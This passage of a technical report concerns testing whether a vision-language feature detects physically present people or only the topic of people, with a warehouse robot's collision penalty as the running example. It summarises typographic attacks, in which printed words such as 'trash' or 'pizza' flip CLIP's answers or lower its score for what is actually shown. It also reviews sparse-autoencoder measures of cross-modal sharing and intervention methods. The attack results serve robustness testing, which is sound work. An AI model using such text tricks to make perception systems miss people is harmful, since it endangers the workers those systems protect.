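The best-known evidence that a network can confuse a word with the thing it names is a photograph of an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it. The Decoder reported that CLIP recognised it as an iPod. Goh and colleagues measured how often such errors occur by printing a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They counted a success when CLIP's top answer changed to the intended wrong class.

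| Printed text | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The most effective text they found worked on 97% of the photographs while changing only about 7% of the pixels. The team had searched for texts that work well, so an average word would be less effective. They found three of the four texts in the table, all except "shark", by looking for units that respond strongly to particular text. The unit for piggy banks, for example, also responds to the words "price" and "cheap". Units that respond to both words and objects therefore helped the team predict where CLIP would go wrong.

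A printed word can also lower a model's score for what is actually in the picture. Printing "pizza" on a picture of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and lowered that of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%. For a robot, the drop is more dangerous than the rise, because large lettering on a jacket might lower the human score of the person wearing it.

People who experimented with CLIP found that better-worded candidate captions reduce these errors considerably. This suggests that the embedding represents the apple as well as the word, so the errors don't prove that CLIP fails to detect the object. If so, the errors arise because the comparison that produces the answer gives the word too much weight.

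Many later models make the same mistake. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The models had to choose between the object and the word. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. GPT-4o lost less than 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8. Both models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better. The words on the notes include "pedestrian", but the photographs show objects, so the results do not measure how often a word makes a model miss a person.

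Some of the improvement seems to come from the language model rather than the image encoder. With the same CLIP encoder, LLaVA scored 58% on the images with notes when its language model had 13 billion parameters and 85% when it had 34 billion. A larger language model can apparently compensate for an encoder that overweights text. A collision penalty computed directly from the encoder's features would not benefit from this, even if the robot answered every question about the scene correctly.

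### What a topic feature and a presence feature would do

The table below lists inputs for a warehouse test and the expected response of three kinds of feature to each. The responses are predictions from the definitions, not measurements. The aisle is the same in every input and is empty except for the person or object in the first column.

| Input | Topic feature for the celebrity | Topic feature for people | Presence feature |
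|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger in the aisle | Low | High | High |
| Celebrity in the aisle | High | High | High |
| Close associate of the celebrity in the aisle | Medium | High | High |
| Portrait of the celebrity on the wall | High | High | Low |
| Celebrity's name on a sign | High | Medium or high | Low |
| Mannequin | Low | High | Low |
| Dog | Low | Low or medium | Low |
| A stranger's jacket, helmet and lunch box | Low | Medium | Low |
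| Nothing | Low | Low | Low |

The test set includes an associate because features for individuals tend to respond to people connected with them, as CLIP's Trump unit does. The portrait, the sign, the mannequin and the belongings are the most useful inputs for separating people as a topic from people who are present, and a test without them cannot distinguish the two. Suppose a tester has 100 images of strangers and 100 of empty aisles, and a topic feature scores every stranger above every empty aisle. The area under the ROC curve is 1.00, and no presence feature could do better. The tester then replaces 50 of the empty aisles with aisles where a life-size portrait hangs, and the feature scores portraits just like strangers. A stranger still scores higher than every empty aisle but, on average, higher than only half of the portraits, so the area falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The tester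 should report the comparisons separately, as 1.00 against empty aisles and 0.50 against portraits, because the average depends on how many portraits the test includes.

The difficult inputs depend on the sensor. A printed portrait nearly disappears in a thermal image because the ink and paper are the same temperature, and an unheated mannequin is no warmer than its surroundings. A topic feature could therefore look like a presence feature in thermal images because portraits barely show up in them. The thermal half of the test needs warm distractors, such as a dog, a running engine or a chair that someone has just left.

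Test inputs that contain people need as much variety as those that don't. If everyone stands upright, faces the camera and wears a safety vest, a feature that responds only to vests will pass the test. Some people should crouch, lie on the floor, stand partly behind a pallet or carry boxes that hide their faces.

### Matched pairs

To compare two modalities, the tester needs pairs of inputs that show the same situation. With colour and thermal cameras, the tester can record from both at once, from nearly the same position, while the person is in the aisle and again after the person has left. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the public LLVIP dataset contains visible and infrared street images with the people labelled, including riders and people squatting on pavements. The survey also found labelling mistakes, such as a rider and passenger marked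 as one person. These mistakes matter more for counting people than for deciding whether anyone is there.

Colour and thermal images taken at the same moment may not show the same people. Ordinary window glass blocks the wavelengths that most thermal cameras use, so a worker behind a window may appear only in the colour image. The tester should label who was in the scene and, for each image, what the sensor could detect. Otherwise the feature will seem to fail when the camera didn't record the person at all.

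Westerhoff and colleagues show a good way to isolate a single change. They made one copy of each photograph with the writing painted over in the colour of the note, so that only the word disappeared, and another with the word put back in a computer font. Among CLIP-type models that did well on the clean pictures, the handwritten and digital words had the same effect on an average of about 85% of the images, and the digital words caused errors more often. A tester can therefore make many of the sign images by editing photographs, and check a smaller number with real signs.

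Text needs different pairs, because the word "worker" alone does not match a photograph of a worker in an aisle. The nearest match is a sentence that reports the same fact, such as "A worker is standing in aisle 4." The sentences "The worker has just left aisle 4" and "A poster in aisle 4 shows a worker" keep the word but remove the person. A topic feature should activate about equally on all three, while a presence feature should activate strongly only on the first. The tester should read the activations at the end of the sentence, since at the word "worker" the model has not yet processed "has just left."

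### Leakage and new people

Visible text can make a feature seem to recognise a person when it only recognises a name. Press photographs often carry captions, and athletes wear their names on their shirts. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* traces vision-language models' reliance on text to training captions that repeat the words visible in an image without describing its content. Testers should therefore cover all the text in a photograph and check that the feature still responds. Mirroring the image is an easy additional check on CLIP, because it changes the model's features for text but barely changes its features for objects.

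*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies components of CLIP's image encoder that carry a disproportionate amount of information about written words. It shows that intervening on these components, without further training, makes CLIP much more reliable at classifying objects that have wrong written labels. The same intervention could be used to check whether a feature responds to a person or to text. If the feature still responds to a photograph afterwards, it is probably responding to the body in the picture.

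The tester's prompt is another source of leakage. A question such as "Is there a person in this image?" contains the word "person", which may activate a topic feature whatever the image shows. Every input should have the same prompt, and that prompt should contain no words for people.

The people in the test images should not appear in the images used to derive the direction. Splitting a video at random does not achieve this, because neighbouring frames show the same person in the same pose. For *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) filmed museum visitors and used a network that recognises people by their appearance to match frames to the right clip. The network succeeded every time when the frames to be compared came from the same moments, but 29% of the time when one set came from the first 40% of each clip and the other from the last 40%. A feature that detects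 people does not have to tell them apart, but familiar clothes and backgrounds can help it in the same way. New people in new aisles make a fairer test, and volunteers whose pictures are not on the internet are better than celebrities, whose pictures were probably in the model's training data.

### Do models distinguish pictures of people from people?

Little work seems to address directly whether networks represent depicted and real people differently. The closest evidence concerns animals and objects. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, collected about 500 images of real things and 700 of look-alikes, including toys, sculptures, drawings and random patterns that happen to resemble something. The 16 categories range from cats to aeroplanes and do not include people. For each category k they subtracted the average CLIP embedding of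 the real examples from that of the look-alikes:

d_k = mean(look-alike images of k) − mean(real images of k)

They then averaged these differences over 15 categories and used the resulting direction to classify images of the sixteenth. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 81% for the best pair of captions and about 58% for always guessing "look-alike". The 88% is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several thresholds. Still, the direction worked on categories not used to compute it, so CLIP appears to have a fairly general signal for whether a thing is real. A tester could try the same direction on people and portraits. A photographic poster may be harder to classify than a toy or a drawing because a photograph reproduces the texture of skin and cloth.

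Driving research has run into this problem with people but has mostly worked around it. *bAdvertisement* (2022) gives an example of an object detector that mistook the people in a bus advertisement for pedestrians. For the pedestrian dataset *CityPersons* (2017), the researchers asked annotators to search each image for "fake humans", such as posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and mark them as regions to ignore. These regions usually count neither for nor against a detector, so it can score well without learning the difference. Testers can still use them as a source of pictures for the portrait and mannequin rows. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) also covers posters and reflections in its labelling rules, and tags people behind glass separately. Labels like these need checking by eye, since *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* gives examples of posters and reflections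 that annotators had labelled as distant groups of people.

Reflections are a special case, because a person in a mirror is real but stands somewhere else. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on photographs with mirrors and glass, asking how many people, cats or other things were visible and how many actually existed. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question about a scene correctly in 13% of cases, while human participants averaged 96%. This measure is strict, because a model that answered each of the roughly seven questions per scene correctly three times out of four, independently, would also score about 13%. But the models were consistently worse at working out which visible images showed the same object than at counting them, and higher resolution did little to help with that, so recent models can evidently detect a reflection and still be wrong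 about what is in the room.

### A topic feature as one part of the judgement

A defender of topic features can reply that no single feature has to identify real people on its own. The system may first detect anything that looks like a person and then determine whether it is real. The human brain seems to do something similar with faces. Cohen and colleagues cite recordings in which the brain at first responded to objects that merely resemble a face, then distinguished them from real faces within about a quarter of a second.

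Chen and colleagues built a system on this plan to disguise the people in their museum videos. A segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, searches for "humans" but also picks out paintings and shadows. A VLM then classifies each candidate as a real person, a flat artwork, a shadow or uncertain. The system treats uncertain cases as people, because a missed visitor would lose their privacy, whereas an unnecessary outline spoils only a little of the background. Chen and colleagues do not report how accurate these classifications are. None of the four labels clearly fits a statue, which has depth and volume like a real body. On three difficult clips the check took a median of 111 seconds per clip, which is far too slow for braking.

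The same preference for caution makes sense in a warehouse. Slowing down for a mannequin delays the robot by a few seconds, so a collision penalty could acceptably rely on a topic feature that responds to every real person, even if the feature also responds to posters. But if the robot passes safety posters every day during training and loses reward only for collisions with real people, its critic may learn a correction that discounts pictures.

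Such a correction could fail on the new sensor even if the topic feature works perfectly. Suppose the critic computes

presence = people − picture

where "people" is the topic score and "picture" is the score on a feature for drawings and prints. In colour images a real worker scores 1 − 0 = 1 and a poster of a worker scores 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct. A thermal image in false colour has flat areas of bright orange and purple, and it may look to the network more like a print than a photograph. If so, a real worker seen through the thermal camera scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the critic treats the worker as a poster. A tester who finds that a shared feature tracks only the topic therefore has to find out what else the critic combines it with, and run every row of the table on that second signal too.

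## Measuring whether two modalities share a feature

With matched pairs, a tester can record how every latent responds to a photograph and to a thermal image of the same scene. The tester then needs a measure that uses these responses to show whether the two modalities share a feature. Researchers have proposed several, mostly for images and text, and two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same latent.

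### Measures that use activations

The table below gives invented activations of three latents on four matched pairs.

| Scene | A: photo | A: thermal | B: photo | B: thermal | C: photo | C: thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker close to the camera | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Worker further away | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hot pipe, nobody there | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hot engine, nobody there | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

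The simplest measure is the modality score, which Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. It is the share of a latent's activation that comes from images:

modality score = mean on images / (mean on images + mean on text)

With photographs in place of images and thermal images in place of text, A scores 1.5 / (1.5 + 0) = 1, B scores 0 and C scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A score near 0.5 marks a latent as multimodal, so C looks shared even though it responds to workers in photographs and to hot machinery in thermal images. A and B each look specific to one modality, but together they track the worker in both.

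The modality score also depends on the mix of test inputs. If half of the photographs show people but only a tenth of the thermal images do, a latent that detects people perfectly scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 and looks specific to photographs. Testing on matched pairs of photographs and thermal images avoids this problem.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from the assumption that a shared concept has the same average energy in every modality:

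mean of z² on images = mean of z² on text

Here z is the latent's activation. (Papadimitriou and colleagues use "energy" for the average activation, without the square.) Latent C passes this test too, with an energy of 2 in each modality. A latent that really does represent people can fail it, because if it responds half as strongly to people in thermal images, its energy there is only a quarter as large. Equal energy is a useful hint when training an SAE, which is how Dhimoïla and colleagues use it, but it can't show whether a latent is shared.

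Correlation on matched pairs is more informative because it compares when latents are active as well as how strongly. A's activations on the four photographs differ from their mean by 2.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −1.5. B's activations on the four thermal images differ from their mean by 1.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. The products of the paired differences add up to 7, and the squared differences add up to 11 for A and 5 for B, so the correlation is 7 / √(11 × 5) = 0.94. The correlation between C on photographs and C on thermal images is −1. Correlation is therefore evidence that A and B share a feature and that C does not represent the same feature in both modalities, the reverse of what the modality score and equal energy suggest.

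The Bridge Score, also from Papadimitriou and colleagues, combines joint activity with the angle between two latents' directions:

bridge(i, j) = mean of (zᵢ on the image × zⱼ on the matching text) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

For A and B the mean product is (12 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 4, so if their directions have a cosine of 0.5, the Bridge Score is 2. C's Bridge Score with itself is 0. Unlike correlation, the Bridge Score does not subtract the means. Two latents that are active at 2 on every input, perhaps because every picture shows a warehouse, also have a mean product of 4, so a pair can have a high Bridge Score just because both latents are always active.

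Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, score a single latent by how similar its inputs are in meaning. They use a separate encoder to measure the similarity between every image and every text that activates the latent, then average the results, giving more weight to strong activations. This multimodal monosemanticity score would probably be low for C, because a worker and a hot pipe have little in common. The method needs no matched pairs, but it needs a second encoder that understands both modalities, which the owner of a new thermal camera may not have.

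### The modality gap and the angle between directions

The Bridge Score is the only one of these measures that takes the latents' directions into account. A direct comparison uses the cosine between two directions, or the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. The distance is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles.

We cannot tell from a modality gap whether these directions differ. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that in CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, the embeddings of two images or two texts are on average closer together than those of an image and a text. Each modality's embeddings form their own cone. At least two arrangements could produce this gap.

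Two arrangements of a three-unit layer can give the same cosine between a worker's photograph and the matching thermal image, even though the modalities share a human direction in only one of them. In the first, the human direction is (1, 0, 0) in both modalities, but every photograph adds an offset of (0, 1, 0) and every thermal image adds (0, 0, 1). The photograph is then (1, 1, 0) and the thermal image is (1, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. In the second, there are no offsets, but the human direction is (1, 0, 0) in photographs and (0.5, 0.87, 0) in thermal images. The cosine is again 0.5, so a tester who measured only the cosine could not tell the two arrangements apart.

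In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the term "cross-modal feature heterogeneity" for cases where a concept has different directions in the two modalities. They prove that whenever there is a modality gap, this is true of at least one concept. But the proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, which rules out offsets like the ones above, so their measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

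### Image and text directions for the same concept

Lee and colleagues took embeddings of photographs and captions from CLIP and three similar models, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. The photographs came from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions and labelled objects. For each model, they trained one SAE on the image embeddings and another on the text embeddings. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, with 8 active at a time. They then computed the correlation between every image latent and every text latent across the matched image-caption pairs, and the cosine distance between the latents' directions.

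Latents with higher correlations had closer directions, as expected if they represented the same concept. But even at correlations of 0.8 and above, the distances between directions did not cluster near zero in any of the four models. Larger versions of all four showed the same pattern.

Correlation is only a proxy for meaning, so the researchers repeated the comparison with human labels. They chose 65 object categories that appeared in at least 50 images and 50 captions. For each category, they picked the image latent that best separated images with the object from images without it, measured by area under the ROC curve. They picked the text latent independently, using the same test on the captions. The mean cosine distance between the two latents' directions was 0.511.

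A distance of 0.511 corresponds to a cosine of 0.489, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the size of the embeddings in smaller CLIP models, almost always have a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15. The image and text directions for a category are therefore clearly related but far from identical. The example closest to a feature for humans is a pair of latents for policemen, with a correlation of 0.63 and a distance of 0.50.

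Part of this distance could be noise, because an SAE trained twice on the same data learns slightly different directions. To check, Lee and colleagues trained two SAEs per modality from different random starting points and compared latents whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.6. The mean distance was 0.168 between two image SAEs, 0.170 between two text SAEs and 0.560 between an image SAE and a text SAE. As cosines, these are about 0.83 within a modality and 0.44 across modalities. If the noise in the two SAEs is independent, the cosine without noise is roughly 0.44/0.83 = 0.53, so noise explains only a small part of the distance between modalities.

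The latents that reappear most reliably between training runs are better aligned. When both latents of a pair ranked in the top 5% for stability, the mean distance fell to about 0.27. The average of 0.560 therefore overstates the misalignment of well-learned concepts, though a measurable difference remains. Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training aligns frequent concepts more strongly than rare ones. If so, a human feature may be better aligned between photographs and captions than most. That would not help much with a thermal camera added after training, since the original training never aligned thermal images with anything.

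### Why one concept can have two latents

Different directions lead to a modality split. Let φ be a concept's direction in images and ψ its direction in text, both of length one, with a cosine of ρ between them. If an SAE has only one latent for the concept, its best choice is the direction halfway between φ and ψ. Both directions score √((1 + ρ)/2) on it, so the squared error for an input of strength 1 is

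1 − (1 + ρ)/2 = (1 − ρ)/2

With ρ at 0.489, this is about 0.26, so the reconstruction loses about a quarter of the squared length. With two latents, one along φ and one along ψ, the error is zero. Ordinary training rewards accurate reconstruction but not using the same latent in both modalities. A large enough dictionary therefore ends up with two latents for the concept. Lee and colleagues prove this for any number n of concepts, if the dictionary has at least 2n latents and each concept is rarely active.

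A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, and it merges those that reduce accuracy the least, which may belong to different concepts. Suppose that the human direction in thermal images has a cosine of 0.49 with the human direction in photographs and 0.8 with the direction for a hot engine. Merging the two human directions leaves an error of 0.26 per input, while merging the thermal human direction with the engine direction leaves 0.10. If all three are equally common and equally strong, the SAE has a lower error with one latent for people and engines in thermal images and another for people in photographs. Dead latents can cause such mergers even in a dictionary that looks large enough.

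A split can also occur when the directions are the same. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each latent's direction to guess whether an input was an image or a text. Many directions did little better than chance, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2, another image-text model, although nearly all the activation in every model came from latents active in only one modality. They attribute this to latents competing for a limited number of places. A neutral direction can score slightly too low in one modality to get a place, as the "human" latent did for the worker's thermal image when "warm surface" took the only one. A tester can tell the two causes apart by looking at the plain dot product before the places are assigned. If it separates people from empty aisles in both modalities, the direction is shared and the split comes from the competition.

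### False absence and false sharing

A tester who looks for a single latent that is active in both modalities can miss a shared concept that is split between an image latent and a text latent. Lee and colleagues showed how severe this error can be by describing images and captions with the latents of two separate SAEs and searching for each image's caption. The right caption came first in 0.0% of cases. After they renumbered the text latents to match the image latents, it came first in 16.0%. The renumbering changed neither the embeddings nor the directions.

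The opposite error comes from training losses that reward alignment. Suppose the loss subtracts λ times the product of a latent's activations on a matched image and text, where λ sets how much alignment counts. For a concept of strength 1, two separate latents leave no reconstruction error and earn no reward, so the loss is 0. A shared latent leaves an error of (1 − ρ)/2 in each modality and is active at √((1 + ρ)/2) in both, so the loss is

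(1 − ρ) − λ(1 + ρ)/2

This is negative when λ exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is about 0.69 for a cosine of 0.489. Above that value, the SAE merges the two directions into one latent. The tester then sees equal activations in both modalities, a modality score of 0.5 and equal energy, even though the directions in the network are still 61 degrees apart.

### SAEs built for several modalities

Lee and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with three remedies for the modality split, using embeddings from a small CLIP model and the same total number of SAE parameters for each.

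| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | Correct class on ImageNet | Categories with matching latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% | 16 of 65 |
| The same, with an energy-alignment loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% | 18 of 65 |
| The same, with a group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% | 5 of 65 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 29 of 65 |

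The last column counts the categories for which the best image latent and the best text latent, chosen independently, were the same latent or a matched pair.

Kaushik and colleagues' group-sparse loss adds a penalty of Σ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²) over all latents, where z and w are the activations on an image and its caption. If the image and caption each activate one latent at strength 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, if they activate the same latent and 2 if they activate different ones. The full method also hides the same random selection of latents from both inputs at each training step. On SigLIP2 embeddings, it raised the number of latents active in both modalities from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288 and lowered the number active in neither from 5,258 to 1,875. A latent counts as active in both if it responds to at least one image and one caption among 10,000 pairs, which is a weak requirement.

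Kaushik and colleagues also trained SAEs on a model of music and text. The two losses without the hiding step raised accuracy at naming musical genres from 37.6% to 70.5%, nearly matching the 71.0% of the original embeddings. This is encouraging for sound, but results on music are not evidence about voices. The group-sparse loss also makes reconstruction less accurate, and Lee and colleagues show that too strong a penalty makes the SAE switch a concept off in both modalities.

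*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit to choose an SAE's latents one at a time. The SAE selects the latent that fits the input best, subtracts its contribution, and then selects the latent that fits the remainder best. For example, a dictionary might have "human" at (1, 0), "thermal style" at (0, 1) and "warm surface" at (0.6, 0.8), and a thermal image of a worker might produce activations of (1, 4). The latents score 1, 4 and 3.8, so an SAE that keeps the top two drops "human". Matching pursuit first subtracts 4 times "thermal style", which leaves (1, 0). "Human" then scores 1 and "warm surface" only 0.6, so matching pursuit selects "human" next. The method takes longer because it compares the remainder with the dictionary at every step.

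Dhimoïla and colleagues added their energy-alignment loss to a matching pursuit SAE and trained it on a million embeddings from each of six models. They split the agreement between matched images and texts into the part from latents active in both modalities and the part from latents active in one, and took the ratio of the first to the second. For the smaller of their two CLIP models, adding the loss raised this ratio from 0.33 to 4.2, so the multimodal latents' share of the agreement rose from about 25% to 81%. The reconstruction error rose from 0.141 to 0.163. For SigLIP2, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. Lee and colleagues' comparison, in which the energy loss appears useless, did not test this combination because they added the loss to an SAE that keeps the top scores.

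An SAE can also have many multimodal latents that mean different things in each modality. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied layers inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM that generates text, whereas most of the other work studies pairs of encoders. Their structured SAE divides each image into regions and penalises latents that spread over several of them. To check whether a latent meant the same thing in both modalities, they had one model describe the image regions that activate it and another summarise the descriptions and compare them with the latent's text inputs.

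At layer 5, the descriptions agreed for 29.4% of the multimodal latents in an ordinary SAE and 33.7% in the structured one. One latent in the structured SAE responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text, much like the invented latent C. At layer 10, agreement was higher in the structured SAE than in the ordinary one (36.6% versus 32.7%), but the share of interpretable latents that were multimodal was lower (48% versus 77%). Multiplying these figures, about 18% of interpretable latents in the structured SAE were both multimodal and consistent, compared with 25% in the ordinary one. Language models made all these judgements, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general finding that latents active in both modalities often don't represent the same concept in each.

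Separate SAEs avoid forced mergers, since neither dictionary has to represent the other modality. Lee and colleagues match the two dictionaries afterwards with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This method matched 29 of the 65 categories, the best result in the comparison. The group-sparse SAE was still better at classifying ImageNet pictures, and its lead widened on a larger CLIP model, where it scored 45.0% against 35.9%.

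Matching latents afterwards requires paired data and can also produce false sharing. The algorithm gives every live latent a partner, even if its concept does not exist in the other modality, so a tester should ignore pairs with low correlations. A looser method, which rotates one whole set of latents onto the other, found the right caption more often (25.5% against 18.7% in a single run). But it blends latents, so the tester can no longer identify a human latent.

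### Whether a shared concept has one direction

Researchers disagree about what these results imply about the networks. Papadimitriou and colleagues think that pairs of latents, one for each modality, connect images with text. Dhimoïla and colleagues reply that latents active in both modalities carry the shared meaning. On their account, latents active in only one modality explain the whole modality gap and mostly represent such things as badly cropped images or patterns of names in text. Lee and colleagues hold that a concept often has a different direction in each modality.

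Some of this disagreement is about how to describe the same embeddings. Suppose the direction for humans is (1, 0) in images and (0.49, 0.87) in text. A dictionary with these two directions has one human latent per modality, as Lee and colleagues would expect. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (0, 1) is equally accurate, since the text direction is 0.49 times (1, 0) plus 0.87 times (0, 1). In this second dictionary, both modalities share (1, 0) as a human latent and (0, 1) is active only in text, which fits the account of Dhimoïla and colleagues. Kaushik and colleagues prove that a fully split dictionary can be rewritten this way whenever matched embeddings point in similar directions, although their construction may need an extra latent for every training pair.

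A tester needs to know whether the network relies on the part that is specific to one modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all latents active in only one modality and measured how often a search still found the right match. With the energy-aligned SAE, this recall fell by 0.125 for the smaller CLIP model and by about 0.02 or less for the other five models. The shared part is therefore nearly sufficient for matching images to captions in most of these models, but their claim that it carries the entire alignment is too strong for the smaller CLIP model. A search also depends only on which caption ranks highest, so it can still succeed after a change that would greatly affect a collision penalty with a fixed threshold.

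Lee and colleagues' experiment with artificial embeddings supports their warning about alignment losses. They set the true directions 0.5 apart and found that increasing the weight of the energy-alignment loss made the latents agree better across modalities but made the SAE recover the true directions less accurately. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a very small weight, about 0.0001, and found no such harm in their own artificial data when the true directions differed. The two findings are compatible if a weak loss only nudges the SAE towards shared latents while a strong one creates shared latents that don't reflect the data.

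### Choosing a measure

A tester looking for one known concept has labels, and can avoid most of these difficulties by starting without an SAE. In each modality, the tester averages the activations for scenes with a person and subtracts the average for the same scenes without one. This cancels any constant offset of the modality, since both averages contain it. The cosine between the two resulting directions measures how closely they agree. To estimate how much of the disagreement is noise, the tester splits the photographs into halves and computes the cosine between the directions from each half. A cosine of 0.5 between modalities is clear evidence of a difference if the cosine between halves is 0.95, but weak evidence of one if it is 0.6.

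The tester should then apply the direction found in photographs, unchanged, to the thermal images and report the area under the ROC curve. This directly tests the second link of the argument. The area can be high even when the cosine between the two directions is low, because the directions may share just enough to separate people from empty aisles.

SAEs are still useful for finding out whether the human feature has several parts. Training a separate SAE for each modality is safest if there is enough thermal data. The tester uses labels to pick the best latents in each modality and then checks their correlation on matched pairs. An SAE trained with an alignment loss can suggest candidates, but its shared latents are not evidence that the modalities share a feature, because the loss may have created them. The modality score and equal energy are useful mainly for sorting a large dictionary.

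*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives another reason to test the sum of related latents as well as single ones. A specialised latent can absorb a broader concept, leaving the general latent inactive even though the information is present. For example, a latent for safety vests might activate instead of the human latent whenever a worker wears one.

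A high correlation can hide rare failures. Suppose that 205 of 1,000 pairs show a person, and that in five of these the person is lying on the floor. If the photograph latent is active for all 205 and the thermal latent for all but those five, with equal strength each time, the correlation is still 0.98. The tester therefore has to count the misses for people on the floor separately, but with only five such pairs the result is very uncertain. If the thermal latent is active for three of the five, the correlation is 0.77 on a test set with no other people, and one more miss lowers it to 0.63.

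Rare features are also the most likely to change between training runs. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings and found an average similarity of only 0.16 between the SAEs' dictionaries. For the 512 most active latents, which accounted for about 99% of all activation, the average similarity was 0.92. The other latents were unstable, though some represented recognisable concepts such as yaks. A latent for people on the floor could easily be one of these unstable latents and be missing from some dictionaries.

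For such a feature, the tester should collect more examples, for instance by asking volunteers to lie down in different aisles, and compute the direction from labels. If an SAE is still necessary, the tester can add the new examples to its training data and train it several times. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that targeted sampling improves access to rare concepts, but they warn that finding a latent in every run does not prove that its label is correct. The latent still has to pass the tests with mannequins, posters and warm engines. If it appears in only some runs, the tester should report every run and rely on the direction from labels, since picking the run with the best match would make sharing look more certain than it is.

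## Testing whether the network uses the feature in both modalities

A direction can pass all of these tests and still have no effect on what the network does with a thermal image. The parts of a network that use a feature sit in particular layers, and they can use only what earlier layers have computed. In each layer of a VLM's language model, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token's activation vector separately. Suppose that an MLP in layer 5 makes the output more cautious whenever the human feature is active. If a sentence about a worker activates the feature in layer 3, but a thermal image of a worker first activates it in layer 18, the MLP will respond only to the sentence, because information passes from earlier layers to later ones and not back. A tester who measures the feature in layer 20 will still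 find it active for both the sentence and the image.

To detect this, the tester has to change the feature inside the network and watch the output.

### Ablation, steering and activation patching

Ablation removes a feature. The tester runs the network on an input, stops at a chosen layer, takes the feature out of the activations h and lets the remaining layers run. For a direction w of length one, the change is

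h′ = h − (h · w) w

This sets the score on w to zero and leaves everything orthogonal to w unchanged. If the output changes, the later layers were using the feature or something that overlaps with it.

Steering adds the feature instead. The tester replaces h with h + αw, which raises the score by α, and checks whether the output changes as expected. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) activated single SAE latents in a VLM's image encoder while the input was an empty image, then asked the language model what it saw. They used the answers as descriptions of the latents.

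In activation patching, the tester records the network's activations on one input, such as a photograph of a worker, then runs the network on another input and overwrites some of its activations with the recorded ones. If the second output changes to match the first, the copied activations carried the information that made the difference. The tester can locate that information by repeating this for different layers and tokens.

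The invented collision cost from the start of this report, 20 × max(0, human + texture − 1.5), shows how the results can differ. A worker scores 1 on both "human" and "texture" in a photograph, but 1 on "human" and 0 on "texture" in a thermal image, so the cost is 10 for the photograph and 0 for the thermal image.

| Change | Cost for the photograph | Cost for the thermal image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
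| Ablation: human score set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering: human score raised by 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Patching: texture score copied from the photograph | No change | 10 |

Ablation changes nothing in the thermal image, but this is ambiguous because the cost was already at its minimum. Steering raises the cost in both modalities, which shows that the cost can respond to the human feature in a thermal image. But a real worker never produces a score of 2, so a tester who only steered might wrongly conclude that the robot is safe. Patching identifies what is missing. A tester needs all three interventions, along with the unmodified outputs.

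Each method also needs a control. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a network, so the tester should also steer with random directions of the same length and check that they have less effect. Setting a score to zero can put the network into a state that no real input produces, so testers often replace the activations with those from a similar input that has a different answer.

### Different components can do the same work

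Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used this kind of ablation to compare how three VLMs do the same five tasks from text and from images. The tasks included counting objects and recalling a fact about a person or landmark. For each task and modality, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task almost alone. They estimated how much each component mattered, kept the most important ones and ablated the rest.

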